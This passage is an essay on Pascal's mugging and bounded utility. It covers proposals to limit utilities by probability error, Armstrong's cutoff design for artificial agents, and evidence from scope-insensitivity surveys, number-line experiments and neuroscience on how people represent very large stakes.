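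## Should an agent's utilities be limited by how well it can judge probabilities?

Misjudging a small probability matters more when the stakes are higher. Overestimating an outcome's probability by one in a million hardly matters if the outcome is a free lunch, but it matters a great deal if the outcome is a trillion happy lives. Some contributors to online discussions of Pascal's mugging have therefore proposed bounding an agent's utilities according to how accurately it can judge probabilities. Nobody would then have to decide how good the best possible outcome is in order to set the bound.

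Supporters of this proposal borrow the term "dynamic range" from sound recording, where it means the ratio of the loudest sound a system can carry to the softest. They define an agent's dynamic range as the ratio of the largest utility difference it recognises to the smallest one it acts on.

### How errors grow with the stakes

Suppose an agent's probability for any event is always within ε of the correct one, meaning the one her evidence supports. Let R now be the difference in utility between her best and worst possible outcomes. Her expected utility for an option can then be wrong by as much as ε × R, but no more. If d is the smallest difference she acts on, this error is too small to matter as long as ε × R is at most d, which means that

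R/d ≤ 1/ε.

When she compares two options, her estimates of them can be off by this amount in opposite directions, so a strict guarantee would require a range half as large.

For example, suppose ε is one in a million and d is the utility of five dollars. Someone offers her a chance at a prize worth a billion times as much as five dollars, and the correct probability of winning is 10^-12. The chance is worth half a cent, but she may put the probability at one in a million and value the chance at $5,000. If no prize could be worth more than a million times as much as five dollars, the same mistake would make her value the chance at about five dollars at most. The threshold d/R from the previous section would then equal ε, so she would refuse to pay five dollars for any chance she couldn't tell from zero.

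The formula also counts against unbounded utility functions in general. If R has a limit, however high, then halving ε halves the largest possible error, so an agent who keeps improving her judgement will eventually be able to rely on her calculations. If R has no limit, no amount of improvement is enough, because for any ε above zero some outcome is large enough for the error to outweigh everything else.

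But the formula gives a surprisingly low bound. In the previous section's example, where K set the bound and five dollars was worth a thousandth of a life, the agent's dynamic range is 1,000 × K, so K can be at most 0.001/ε. If she judges probabilities to within one in a million, which is better than most people could claim for unfamiliar events, K can be at most 1,000 lives. She would then consider saving 10,000 people almost as good as saving everyone alive. To justify a K of 10 billion, she would have to judge every probability to within 10^-13.

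Instead, she could raise the bound by ignoring small differences. A foundation that only makes grants of a million dollars, each enough to save 200 lives at the same price, could take 200 lives as the smallest difference it acts on. With the same ε, its K could be 200 million. But this is still a small fraction of the world's population, and the foundation would have given up comparing smaller grants.

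### Is there a smallest probability an agent can judge?

The argument assumes that an agent's error can be as large for tiny probabilities as for ordinary ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. An agent with an absolute error of ε can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, whatever the correct probability is. With a relative error of ε, its belief can lie between the correct probability divided by 1 + ε and the correct probability multiplied by 1 + ε. Absolute error is like rounding to a fixed number of decimal places, and relative error is like rounding to a fixed number of significant figures.

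An agent whose probability estimates have only relative error has no probability floor. If her estimates can be off by up to a factor of two at every scale, and the correct probability that a mugger is honest is 10^-16, her estimate will fall between 5 × 10^-17 and 2 × 10^-16. If his promise is worth a thousandth of her wallet at the correct probability, she will value it at no more than two thousandths, however large the promise is. She therefore doesn't need a bound to protect her from her own errors. They cause trouble only when an enormous possible gain competes with an enormous possible loss of similar probability, because an error of a factor of two can then determine which outweighs the other in her calculation.

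Many very small probabilities seem to be of this kind. Nobody can tell by intuition whether an event has a chance of 10^-30 or 10^-31, but it is easy to calculate that a fair coin has a chance of about 8 × 10^-31 of landing heads a hundred times in a row. If the coin actually lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the correct figure is about seven times higher. This relative error is large, but far too small to make the calculation useless.

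But the calculation assumes that the coin has a tails side. If one coin in a billion has two heads, the chance of a hundred heads is about 10^-9, which is more than 10^21 times the original answer. An agent can make similar mistakes about her own faculties. She may have misread the coin, misremembered the rules of probability or lost the ability to notice errors in her reasoning.

This possibility of malfunction is the best candidate for a probability floor. Let m be the chance that an agent's senses or reasoning have failed in some judgement. If q is the probability of a claim according to her reasoning, assuming that it is sound, and r is its probability if her faculties have failed, then her overall probability should be

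(1 − m) × q + m × r.

Suppose careful reasoning puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at 10^-30, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that this reasoning has failed, in which case the probability is 10^-8. The overall probability is then about 10^-14, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the reasoning has failed. More careful reasoning wouldn't reduce this figure unless it also reduced the chance of failure or the probability of his keeping the promise if the reasoning has failed.

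If an agent might be malfunctioning, she can't lower her probabilities as far as she would like, and this makes matters worse if her utility function is unbounded. A mugger who would otherwise have had to promise her 10^30 happy days in exchange for one has to promise only a little over 10^14. A defender of bounded utility might argue that she therefore has to limit her utilities instead.

But the possibility of malfunction can't keep the probability of every claim above the same floor. Imagine a lottery with a trillion tickets, exactly one of which wins. The tickets' chances must add up to one, so they can't all be as high as one in a million, even for an agent who suspects that her mind is failing. She can also easily see that a thousand tickets are better than one, although both chances are far below one in a million. Similarly, the mugger can't be about to deliver both exactly 10^20 happy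 days and exactly 10^30, so the probabilities of the different amounts must add up to at most one and eventually shrink towards zero. They may not shrink as fast as the amounts grow, so this doesn't protect her from the mugger, but it does rule out the single floor that the formula for the dynamic range requires.

The possibility of malfunction does limit how far evidence can change an agent's probabilities. Suppose there is a 10^-12 chance that her senses fail and give her a certain experience, whether or not a hypothesis is true. That experience can then multiply the odds on the hypothesis by at most 10^12, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 10^-30 can rise to no more than about 10^-18. But this limit doesn't imply that she can't distinguish small probabilities from one another, since she might have had good reasons for starting at 10^-30.

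Even where there is an absolute floor, a limited dynamic range protects an agent only within a single decision. In an example from *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, an agent receives one unit of utility at each step until something goes wrong and nothing afterwards, with later steps counting for less. One action is safe and the other goes wrong with probability ε, but an agent with an absolute error of ε can mistake the risky action for the safe one. If ε is one in a thousand, taking the risky action once does little harm, but taking it a thousand times leaves only a 37 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong. The paper proves that the agent isn't much safer if its errors are random and may fall on either side of the correct probability. Its expected loss is then within a factor of 16 of the limit for the worst errors of the same size if the error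 is absolute, and within a factor of 32 if it is relative.

### Planning for mistakes

An agent who knows that she misjudges probabilities could also correct for this without changing her utilities. Russell explores this in his dialogue between Pascal and Arnauld. Pascal expects to meet more muggers, and Arnauld persuades him to decide in advance how he will respond, taking into account the mistakes he is likely to make when he meets them.

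In their simple model, half of all muggers have a 10^-16 probability of being honest and the other half have a 10^-20 probability, but Pascal can't tell the two types apart and guesses at random. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, p, and offers 1.5/p happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. By Pascal's estimate at the time, every offer has an expected value of 1.5 happy days, so he should accept it.

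When Pascal makes his plan, however, he knows that his guess will carry no information. Whatever he guesses, the mugger's average probability of being honest is half of 10^-16 plus half of 10^-20, or about 5 × 10^-17. If he guesses 10^-16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are worth only 0.75 days in expectation, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500 days in expectation, so he should plan to accept. Pascal should therefore pay only the muggers who seem less honest to him.

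Pascal finds this bizarre, and objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should keep his probability at 5 × 10^-17 when he meets a mugger. The mugger would then base his offer on this figure, and Pascal would again plan to accept every time. Arnauld agrees, but points out that real estimates are seldom worthless, so Pascal should adjust his probability somewhat, and may misjudge how much.

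The correction in this model is small. When Pascal guesses a probability of 10^-16, he should roughly halve the value of the offer. This protects him from a mugger who promises a 50 per cent return, but not from one who promises a hundredfold return.

Arnauld's second model allows larger corrections. He supposes that Pascal's errors follow a normal distribution on the scale of log odds, which for small probabilities is nearly the same as counting orders of magnitude. Pascal is then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors balance on the logarithmic scale but not when Pascal calculates expected utilities. The average of 10^-16, 10^-15 and 10^-14 is 3.7 × 10^-15, almost four times the middle value, because the highest outweighs the others. An estimator who is unbiased about orders of magnitude will therefore overestimate small probabilities on average.

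Whether Pascal should lower a particular estimate also depends on what he believed beforehand. Russell has him start with a normal distribution centred on 10^-16, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that he is about 95 per cent confident that the correct probability lies between 10^-20 and 10^-12. The standard deviation of his errors is three orders of magnitude. His corrected probability then takes three steps to calculate:

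1. He moves 4/13 of the way from 10^-16 to his new estimate, counting in orders of magnitude, because the variances are 4 for his earlier belief and 9 for his errors. If the estimate is 10^-12, this takes him to about 10^-14.77.
2. He is still uncertain about the answer, with a variance of 36/13, or about 2.77.
3. He averages over this uncertainty. As in the example with three probabilities, the high end dominates, and the average is about 3.19 orders of magnitude above the centre. This gives 10^-11.58, or 2.6 × 10^-12.

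So an estimate of 10^-12 should go up by a factor of about 2.6, but Russell gives a 225-fold reduction. That figure and his other corrections would be right if Pascal's earlier belief were centred on 10^-20, so the stated centre of 10^-16 is probably a slip. With 10^-16 as the centre, the corrections are as follows.

| Pascal's estimate | Corrected probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-20 | 9 × 10^-15 | Up about 900,000-fold |
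| 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^-13 | Up about 1,500-fold |
| 10^-12 | 2.6 × 10^-12 | Up about 2.6-fold |
| 10^-10 | 1.1 × 10^-11 | Down about 9-fold |
| 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-11 | Down about 220-fold |

Pascal should lower estimates above about 4 × 10^-12, the average of his earlier distribution, and raise estimates below it. He should refuse a hundredfold return only when his estimate is higher than about 3 × 10^-9, which would be unusually trusting of a man who claims magical powers.

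Russell's main conclusion doesn't depend on the figures. The reduction is always finite, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more. If Pascal's estimate is 10^-8, a promised return of 300-fold is enough. The less reliable Pascal's estimates are, the more he should fall back on his earlier average of 4 × 10^-12, but this is still above zero, so some finite number of happy days will outweigh it. Allowing for error can change which probability an agent should use, but it gives her no reason to stop multiplying that probability by the size of the prize.

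Correcting for error can even make long shots more attractive. In Arnauld's example, charitable people must choose between protective nets and a speculative project. If their estimate of the project's chances were surprisingly low, they would have a reason to raise it, which might make the project the better choice.

### Cutting off only the improbable extremes

A fixed bound also limits utilities in cases where the agent knows the probabilities perfectly well. If she can choose between a million lives and a billion, each for certain, errors in her probabilities give her no reason to treat the two as nearly equal. Stuart Armstrong tries to avoid this in *Anti-Pascaline agent*, a proposal for the design of artificial agents. He points out that high utilities cause trouble only in combination with low probabilities, and suggests what he admits is an unprincipled way to remove just that combination.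 It works like this:

1. The designer chooses a utility function, which may be unbounded, and a small probability ε.
2. The agent considers every policy it could adopt. A policy settles in advance how it will respond to anything it might observe.
3. For each policy, the agent finds an upper cutoff, which is the lowest utility that it has a chance of at most ε of reaching or exceeding. It finds a lower cutoff in the same way.
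4. It treats any outcome above the upper cutoff as if it were only as good as the cutoff, and any outcome below the lower cutoff as if it were only as bad.
5. It calculates the expected utility of each policy from these adjusted numbers and adopts the policy with the highest.

Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent, and a policy has a 90 per cent chance of yielding nothing, a 9.99 per cent chance of yielding 10 units and a 0.01 per cent chance of yielding a million. Its ordinary expected utility is about 101, nearly all of which comes from the million. But the chance of getting more than 10 units is below ε, so the agent counts the million as 10, and the expected utility falls to 1. With any ε well above 10^-16, an agent that met Bostrom's mugger and expected no other long shots would keep its wallet. The agent would still count a million units in full if it were certain to get them.

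The agent has to evaluate whole policies because applying a cutoff to one decision at a time gives different answers. Armstrong shows this with coupons that each have a small chance of paying one unit of utility and cost almost nothing. If the agent is offered only one coupon, with a chance of 0.75ε, it refuses because the chance is below the cutoff ε. If it knows it will get the same offer twice, it buys both coupons, because together they give it a chance of about 1.5ε. An agent that considered each offer separately would refuse both.

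The opposite can happen too. A coupon with a 1.5ε chance of paying out is worth buying if someone is certain to offer it. If the chance of an offer is only 50 per cent, the overall chance of a payout is 0.75ε, and the best policy is not to buy. But a short-sighted agent would buy the coupon once someone offered it. Armstrong concludes that when his agent builds short-sighted subagents to act for it, it will sometimes want to give them a higher ε than its own, sometimes a lower one and sometimes the same.

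One commenter on the post worries that a self-driving car that ignores risks below one in 10,000 might regularly overtake into oncoming traffic and have a terrible accident after about 10,000 attempts. An agent that evaluated its whole policy would avoid this, because 10,000 such risks add up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident. But if a million cars each had their own agent, and each agent's policy carried a lifetime risk of 0.9 in 10,000, every agent would ignore the risk and about 90 cars would crash. A single agent in charge of all the cars would take the same risks seriously, and it is hard to see why the number of agents should matter when the accidents are the same.

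Another commenter suggests that the agent could get around its own cutoff by setting up a kind of insurance company to buy its subagents' long shots at roughly their fair price. With enough long shots, the chance that at least one pays off could be above ε, even if each one's chance is below it.

The cutoff protects the agent from the mugger whose promise has a probability of 10^-16, but it also leaves the agent very sensitive to small errors about a prize whose probability is close to ε. In the example with the million units, if their probability rose from just below 0.1 per cent to just above it, the policy's expected utility would jump from about 1 to about 1,000. An agent that can judge probabilities only to within ε can't tell which side of the cutoff the probability is on.

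### Bounds that rise with evidence

If the range of an agent's utilities depends on how accurately she judges probabilities, it should presumably widen as she learns more. Some contributors to the online discussions accept this, and think even enormous utilities are acceptable in an agent who has gathered enough evidence to support them.

How much evidence this takes depends on the kind of evidence. A bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis, so fifty bits multiply them by about 10^15. If the range an agent can support doubles with each bit, it can grow very quickly, but it still couldn't reach a googolplex, which would require more than three googols of bits. Learning from repeated trials is much slower. Someone who has watched n independent trials without an accident can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an accident in each trial is below about 3/n, so she would need to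 see three quadrillion such trials to support a range of 10^15 in this way.

Letting the bound rise would help the designer in the previous section, who set K at 10 billion and then discovered that the universe had room for far more people. Armstrong's design has a similar advantage, because its cutoff depends on what the agent could achieve with a probability above ε. If a policy gave the agent a good chance of creating 10^20 happy lives, the agent would count them all.

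However, a bound that moves with evidence gives an agent reason to avoid the evidence. Suppose her utilities are bounded at a million units today, but tonight she will learn something that raises the bound to a billion. Tomorrow she must choose between 900,000 units for certain and a prize of a billion units if a fair coin lands heads. Under today's bound, the prize counts as only a million, so the coin toss is worth 500,000 and she prefers the certain option. But she knows she will choose the toss tomorrow, because it will then be worth 500 million. By today's standard, that choice loses 400,000 units, so she would give up almost that much today to avoid the evidence, even though it doesn't concern the coin or the prize.

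An agent with a fixed utility function who updates her probabilities correctly has no such reason to pay. At worst, free information doesn't change her decision. Armstrong's agent avoids the problem by choosing its entire policy once, before any evidence arrives. But Armstrong acknowledges that no realistic agent could compare every possible policy. An agent that reapplied the cutoff as it went along would change its mind in the same way, as with the coupon that is worth buying only once it has appeared.

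### Do poor estimates make an outcome matter less?

The main objection to all these proposals is that they change utilities to address a problem with probabilities. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* gives the example of an agent that can give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance of an outcome with a utility of 4/ε. The chance has an expected utility of 2, twice what the agent would give up, but the agent refuses. The commenter replies that a utility of 4/ε means the outcome is worth this risk. As in the previous section, either the designer distrusts the agent's probabilities or the utility function she gave it doesn't represent her values.

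Armstrong answers that people's values are less settled than this assumes. They are fairly firm about everyday events but much more tentative about astronomical ones. In his view, people start with desires, moral sentiments and principles, and have to decide from these which utility function to adopt. One such principle, treating the happiness of similar beings alike, leads naturally to an unbounded function, but many who accept it don't want muggers to be able to exploit them. His design is meant to let them follow the principle as far as they can without that result.

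The commenter doubts that such people need the protection. Someone who really wanted astronomical outcomes would have better ways to pursue them than giving money to strangers. The mugger's offer would be her best chance only if she were certain that nothing else in the future of the universe could produce as much utility. If she somehow were certain of this, paying might be reasonable. This argument makes the mugger less threatening, but the larger problem remains, because she would still devote everything she had to whichever long shot looked best.

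Armstrong's answer gives us a reason to reconsider what we value, but it doesn't explain why the accuracy of our probabilities should decide what we value. In ordinary cases it clearly doesn't. Suppose 50,000 people live below a dam, and the official responsible for it thinks its chance of failing is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. A repair that would remove the danger costs as much as saving ten lives by other means. If the higher figure is right, the expected loss is 50 lives and she should pay for the repair. If the lower one is right, the expected loss is half a life and she should leave the dam alone. She therefore has good reason to hire an engineer to find out which is right. Without that advice, her best choice is to make the repair and give up the ten lives the money could have saved. The advice would reduce her average loss to 5.25 lives, so it is worth up to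 4.75 lives.

Now suppose that she follows the dynamic-range rule. Her ε is about one in 1,000 and the smallest difference she acts on is one life, so she counts no disaster as worse than the loss of 1,000 lives. The expected loss from a failure is now at most one life. The repair isn't worth ten lives on either figure, so she no longer has a reason to find out which is correct. Under this rule, she cares less about the people below the dam because she knows too little about the dam itself.

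A more modest case for the rule treats it as a precaution and makes no claim about what outcomes are worth. To correct his estimates as Arnauld recommends, Pascal has to know how reliable they are and what he should have believed beforehand, and he may be wrong about both. Setting a cap requires knowing only an upper limit on the error. Someone who built an artificial agent and couldn't find out how its probabilities went wrong might reasonably prefer the cap, even if she valued lives linearly, because it would limit the damage, measured by the agent's own utilities, that a single mistaken probability could do.

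By her measure, though, the damage could still be very large. If the agent turned down an even chance of a billion lives for a certain 900,000, it would give up about 499 million lives in expectation, even though it knew the gamble's probability exactly.

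## Can people represent stakes as large as a googolplex, and does it matter if they cannot?

Nobody can picture a googolplex of anything. Some people conclude that nobody's utilities can be that large either, because a finite brain cannot represent them. Others reply that we can value things we cannot picture, just as we can do arithmetic with numbers we cannot picture.

Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have run experiments relevant to this dispute. The largest numbers in these experiments are in the trillions, far smaller than a googolplex, but the results give some idea of how people's feelings, number sense and choices change as numbers grow.

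### Paying to save birds

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to use surveys to put a price on the harm to wildlife, and it hired a group of economists to find out whether such surveys work. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) describe the best known of the resulting experiments in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. It concerned ducks and geese that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. The researchers asked people for the most their household would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. Different versions of the questionnaire gave the number of birds as 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

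In May and June 1991, recruiters gave these questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. Each shopper received one version at random. The economists discarded 29 per cent of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or wrote zero in protest at the question, and in a few cases because the figure was implausibly high. The remaining 855 answers were as follows.

| Birds saved | Answers | Median | Mean | Mean per bird |
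|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Economists call this scope insensitivity. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When Desvousges and colleagues adjusted for the shoppers' characteristics, their preferred model gave means of $59, $59 and $71, and these differences weren't significant either. A second model, which fitted the answers less well, gave about $80 for the two smaller numbers of birds and $123 for the largest, a borderline significant difference. Desvousges and colleagues note that they would have needed samples roughly twice as large to confirm a difference like the one between $59 and $71. The number of birds may therefore have had some effect, but it was small for a hundredfold increase.

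These figures fit an unbounded utility function as well as a bounded one. The mean rose by 10 per cent when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. If every further hundredfold increase raised it by another 10 per cent, the mean would double each time the number of birds gained 14 or 15 zeros, and it would eventually pass any limit. However, no household can pay more than it has, so payments would level off even if the value people placed on the birds did not.

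It's also unclear whether the shoppers were valuing birds at all. When the economists tried out early drafts, many people guessed what the programme would cost instead of deciding what it was worth to them. Some were more worried about children falling into the ponds. The economists changed the wording to deal with both problems, but the final answers may still have expressed a general attitude to wildlife, which would be much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

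Each shopper also saw only one of the numbers. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, points out in a 2010 foreword that people in shops can compare the alternatives before they buy. He cites later research in which people responded more strongly to quantity when they could choose among several amounts. Someone who saw all three versions of the bird question might well have offered more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

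Exxon stood to gain if the surveys proved unreliable, but Boyle writes that the company didn't influence the choice of experiments, and Desvousges recalls expecting the survey to pass this simple test. In the same project, people also offered about as much to reduce the effects of oil spills under 50,000 gallons as to reduce those of all spills. Other economists asked about wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference in the amounts offered, though this is a weaker test because the largest area was less than twice the size of the smallest.

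Critics of these surveys have sometimes claimed that hardly anyone else has tested for scope insensitivity using separate groups of people. Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counts more than 30 such tests, so the bird survey shouldn't stand for the whole literature. In 2010, Boyle still thought it was hard to establish whether people's answers in these surveys respond to scope.

### Placing a million on a line

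A person may care equally little about 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds and still know which number is larger and by how much. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) tested American adults' understanding of numerical size by asking them to mark where large numbers belong on a line.

On a 30-centimetre line from a thousand to a billion, a million would belong about 0.3 millimetres from the left end, because it is only a thousandth of a billion. About half of the participants placed numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put a million roughly in the middle, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equal steps on a scale. They spaced numbers evenly within each half, so they would have put 500,000 about a quarter of the way along and 500 million about three quarters.

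Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* reports that about 35 per cent of participants followed this pattern, but notes that the samples weren't large. Later experiments with lines covering many orders of magnitude found signs of such steps more widely.

Hofstadter (1982) makes a similar point with a joke about someone who dreads the end of the world much more when it is a million years away than when it is a billion years away. The joke works because hardly anyone has a gut reaction to the difference between two huge numbers. Hofstadter finds newspaper headlines about trillion-dollar defence budgets and $750 billion overruns funny for the same reason.

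A misplaced mark doesn't prove that someone misunderstands the quantity, though. Chesney and Matthews (2013) suggested that people who can represent a range of numbers evenly might still place them unevenly if they misread the symbols. They tested this by showing adults the same numbers in different formats. Adults can misread even familiar symbols. On a line from 0 to 1,000, they tend to put 398 too far to the left of 401, although they presumably know that the numbers are only three apart. Similarly, someone who puts a million in the middle of a line ending at a billion may be able to say at once that a billion is a thousand millions.

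The participants who succeeded matter more for the argument about googolplexes. They probably couldn't picture a billion objects any better than the others, but they could work out that a million is a thousandth of a billion and mark the line accordingly. In the same way, we can work out without a vivid impression of either number that on a line from zero to a googolplex, a googol belongs so close to zero that no microscope could separate them.

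### Brain cells that rescale

Neither experiment measures how the brain represents value when it makes a choice. Neuroscientists studying this have concentrated on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) traces the evidence that this region represents the value of options back to early work on reward. Some cells, for example, responded to an odour that predicted a certain juice, but responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and others developed such findings into a theory that these cells supply the values an animal compares when it chooses.

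*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* examines cells of this kind in monkeys that chose between different juices. Each cell's firing rate rose linearly with the value of the juice on offer, but the slope depended on the range of values available at the time. When the range was wider, each additional drop of juice produced a smaller increase in firing.

Suppose a cell can fire at most 20 extra times a second. If the monkey is offered between zero and two drops, each drop adds 10 firings a second. If the offers run from zero to ten drops, each drop adds only 2, so an offer of two drops adds 4 instead of 20. The cell uses its whole limited range in both cases.

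This is weaker evidence than it first seems that utilities have to fit within a limited signal. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of apple juice as worth two drops of grape juice. If the experimenter doubles the range of apple juice on offer, the slope for apple juice halves. If the rest of the brain did not correct for this change, the monkey should now treat one drop of apple juice as worth only one drop of grape juice. But the monkeys' preferences between the juices stayed the same when the ranges changed, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the range.

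Similar signals exist in people. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making in human frontal cortex*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains bid for snacks in an auction. Activity at many sites rose with the value a patient placed on the snack. At the same time, activity at some other sites in the orbitofrontal cortex also depended on the value of the snacks offered earlier.

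The brain may not need to store each option's value on a fixed scale. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two images one after the other, each standing for a reward. When the second image appeared, many cells encoded the difference in value between the two rewards. Knowing that difference is enough to choose the better option, even without a record of how good either one is in absolute terms.

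These results make it harder to argue that utility is bounded because the signal is, since a signal with a fixed maximum can support preferences over a changing range. But nobody has tested the correction beyond the amounts of juice a monkey will drink or the snacks a patient will bid for, and it might work for a tenfold change in range but fail for a change by a factor of 10^90.

### The argument from a finite brain

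People on the LessWrong forum argued over this inference at length under a post about a different subject. In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected to valuing people less merely because they live later. He also criticised would-be designers of artificial intelligence who planned to make their machines ignore everything more than a thousand years away because their mathematics couldn't cope with an endless future. In the comments, he told one designer who favoured a bounded utility function never to build one into a machine if his own was unbounded. Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky assumed any human's utility function was unbounded.

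One participant argued that people cannot represent stakes as large as a googolplex. The brain registers pleasure, pain, desire and aversion through chemicals such as dopamine and through the firing rates of cells. Chemical levels and firing rates have a maximum, so in his view the utilities they represent must have one too. He guessed that a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values, would be enough to describe human decisions, even decisions about numbers of people that take 256 bits to write down. He also thought we should expect scope insensitivity if people's utilities are bounded.

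Several others replied that he was confusing a utility function with a part of the brain. A utility function only describes an agent's preferences between gambles, so nothing in the agent's brain has to correspond to the function's values. A limit on dopamine would therefore not imply a limit on utility.

Even if the brain uses dopamine to represent utility, the amount of dopamine might not correspond to the amount of utility. One commenter suggested that dopamine rises for a while when someone's situation improves and then returns to its usual level. It would then work like a light that flashes whenever a runner completes a lap. The flash never gets brighter, but it can mark any number of laps. The commenter drew on research into happiness. This research suggests that people who become rich are happier for a time and then feel much as they did before, but they may still be right to prefer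 being rich.

The most direct reply is that a finite system can follow a rule with no upper limit. One commenter pointed out that his brain, at about 1,300 cubic centimetres, understands the function f(x) = 3x perfectly well. Another said he would always prefer fewer people to be tortured, however large the numbers, and that this single statement covered infinitely many cases.

A memory of 300 bits can distinguish about 10^90 levels of utility, since 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. To distinguish a googolplex of levels, a brain would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Yet the rule "n lives are worth n" fits in a sentence and assigns a value to every number of lives up to a googolplex.

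The size of an agent's memory therefore limits how many utilities it can tell apart, but not how large they can be. A two-bit memory has four states, which could stand for 0, 1, a googol and a googolplex. An agent also doesn't need to write out two numbers to compare them. Anyone who understands Knuth's up-arrow notation can see that 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger than 3↑↑↑3, although neither would fit in a brain if written in full.

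The participant who began the argument wasn't persuaded. He said we can't learn the shape of human utility far from zero by extending a line through a few cases near zero. For example, pain may seem proportional to the number of lashes at first, but it doesn't stay proportional. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the rule "n lives are worth n" must describe their own preferences because it works for small numbers. But it concerns whether people actually follow the rule, and gives no reason to think a finite brain couldn't.

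In one sense, a finite brain does guarantee a bound on utility. A person can consider only finitely many offers in her lifetime, so if each has a finite utility, one of them must have the highest. But this bound doesn't protect her from the mugger, because it can be as high as the utility of the best offer he has time to describe, and he needs only six symbols to write 3↑↑↑↑3.

komponisto's *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* proposes that the value of an outcome should grow only with its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that fully describes it. An outcome with a utility of N would then take at least about N bits to describe. A vast number of identical happy planets would be worth far less than the value of one planet multiplied by their number, because a short program can copy the same planet over and over. Even the shortest description of an outcome with a utility of a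 googolplex would therefore be too long for any brain to hold.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that a fairly short program could find such an outcome. The program would simulate komponisto's brain and go through every possible scenario until the brain assigned one the required utility. It would need descriptions of the brain and the number, but not of the scenario. komponisto answered that this assumes his brain can calculate the utilities it assigns. It can't if those utilities depend on complexity, because no program can calculate the complexity of every scenario.

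This answer blocks Wei Dai's program, but if komponisto's brain can't calculate his utilities, something else has to make them his. When Wei Dai asked whether he assigned a utility of −3↑↑↑↑3 to any scenario, komponisto said probably not, at least with his current brain.

### Could anyone's choices show such a preference?

A stronger argument concerns what it would mean to have a value so large, rather than how brains store values. Suppose saving one life has a utility of 1 and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If another outcome has a utility of a googolplex, then by definition you are indifferent between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-googolplex chance of that outcome. Valuing something that highly just means accepting such odds, so there ought to be something you could do that would show you accept them.

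Nobody could run the lottery. A fair coin would have to land heads about 3.3 × 10^100 times in a row, and a machine tossing a coin a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10^26 tosses. An experimenter could still describe the lottery and ask you to pay five dollars for a ticket.

But paying wouldn't show that you valued the prize at anything like a googolplex. You might have misunderstood the question, or the experimenter might be able to grant the prize and choose to reward people who pay. As long as these possibilities together have a probability well above one in a googolplex, they matter more to your decision than the coin does. If you think there is a one-in-10^20 chance that paying will get you the prize in one of these ways, your decision to pay shows only that the prize is worth at least 10^20 times as much to you as five dollars.

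By jsteinhardt's reasoning, if you turned down the same ticket with the same beliefs, you must value the prize at less than 10^20 times as much as five dollars. A person's choices can therefore show that the value she places on a particular prize is below some limit. They can also show that this value is large, but only up to roughly one divided by the smallest probability she can really believe she faces.

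People can get around this restriction by building up a large ratio from ordinary gambles. Suppose you are indifferent between prize A for certain and a one-in-ten chance of prize B, and between prize B for certain and a one-in-ten chance of prize C, where losing either gamble gets you nothing. C must then be worth a hundred times as much as A. Ninety such comparisons would give a ratio of 10^90, and none would involve a probability smaller than one in ten. Someone who made one comparison every second for 80 years could reach a ratio of 10 to the power of 2.5 billion.

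So the argument goes too far if its conclusion is that choices can never support large utilities. They could easily support a utility of 10^18, which is large enough for the mugging problem to arise. But a googolplex would require 10^100 comparisons, each with a new prize that you recognise as better than the last. The method also assumes that your preferences are consistent. If you accept every comparison in the chain but refuse the single long-shot gamble that they together imply you should take, your choices don't determine a utility for the final prize.

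You could save time by announcing a rule that covers every comparison. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed such a case, in which a powerful being offers you a choice between two options. It will either kill n people for certain, or kill 2n people with a probability of 99.999 per cent and otherwise nobody. The number n is too large to define in your lifetime. One commenter thought we should choose the first option however large n is.

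If D(n) is the utility lost when n people die, this preference means that D(n) is less than 0.99999 × D(2n). Every doubling of n must therefore increase the loss by at least one part in 100,000. These increases compound, so the loss has no limit. But an agent whose loss is 1 − e^(−n/K), with K at 10 billion, would switch to the gamble once n exceeded about 115 billion, because the second n deaths would then add less to the expected loss than the small chance of saving everyone would take away.

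Those making the finite-brain argument replied that the brain could make such a choice with a few bits, by treating one option as a lot of death and the other as somewhat less. That explains how someone might give the answer, but it doesn't rule out her giving the same answer for every n, which is all an unbounded function requires.

It's less clear how much her answer tells us about what she would do. Suppose a woman who has never earned more than $50,000 a year promises always to give away a tenth of her income, whatever it is. Her promise is good evidence about what she would do with $60,000 but weak evidence about what she would do with $10 billion, because she might not stay committed to it at that income. Someone who states a preference about every possible number of deaths has even less experience to support it.

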